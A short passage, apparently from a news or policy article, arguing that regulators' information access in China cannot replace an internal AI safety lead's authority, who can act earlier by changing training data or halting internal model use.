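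Regulators' access to information also cannot replace a safety lead's authority inside the company. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so a regulator might not ask about them. A regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but a safety lead can act much earlier, for example by changing the training data or stopping staff from using a model internally.
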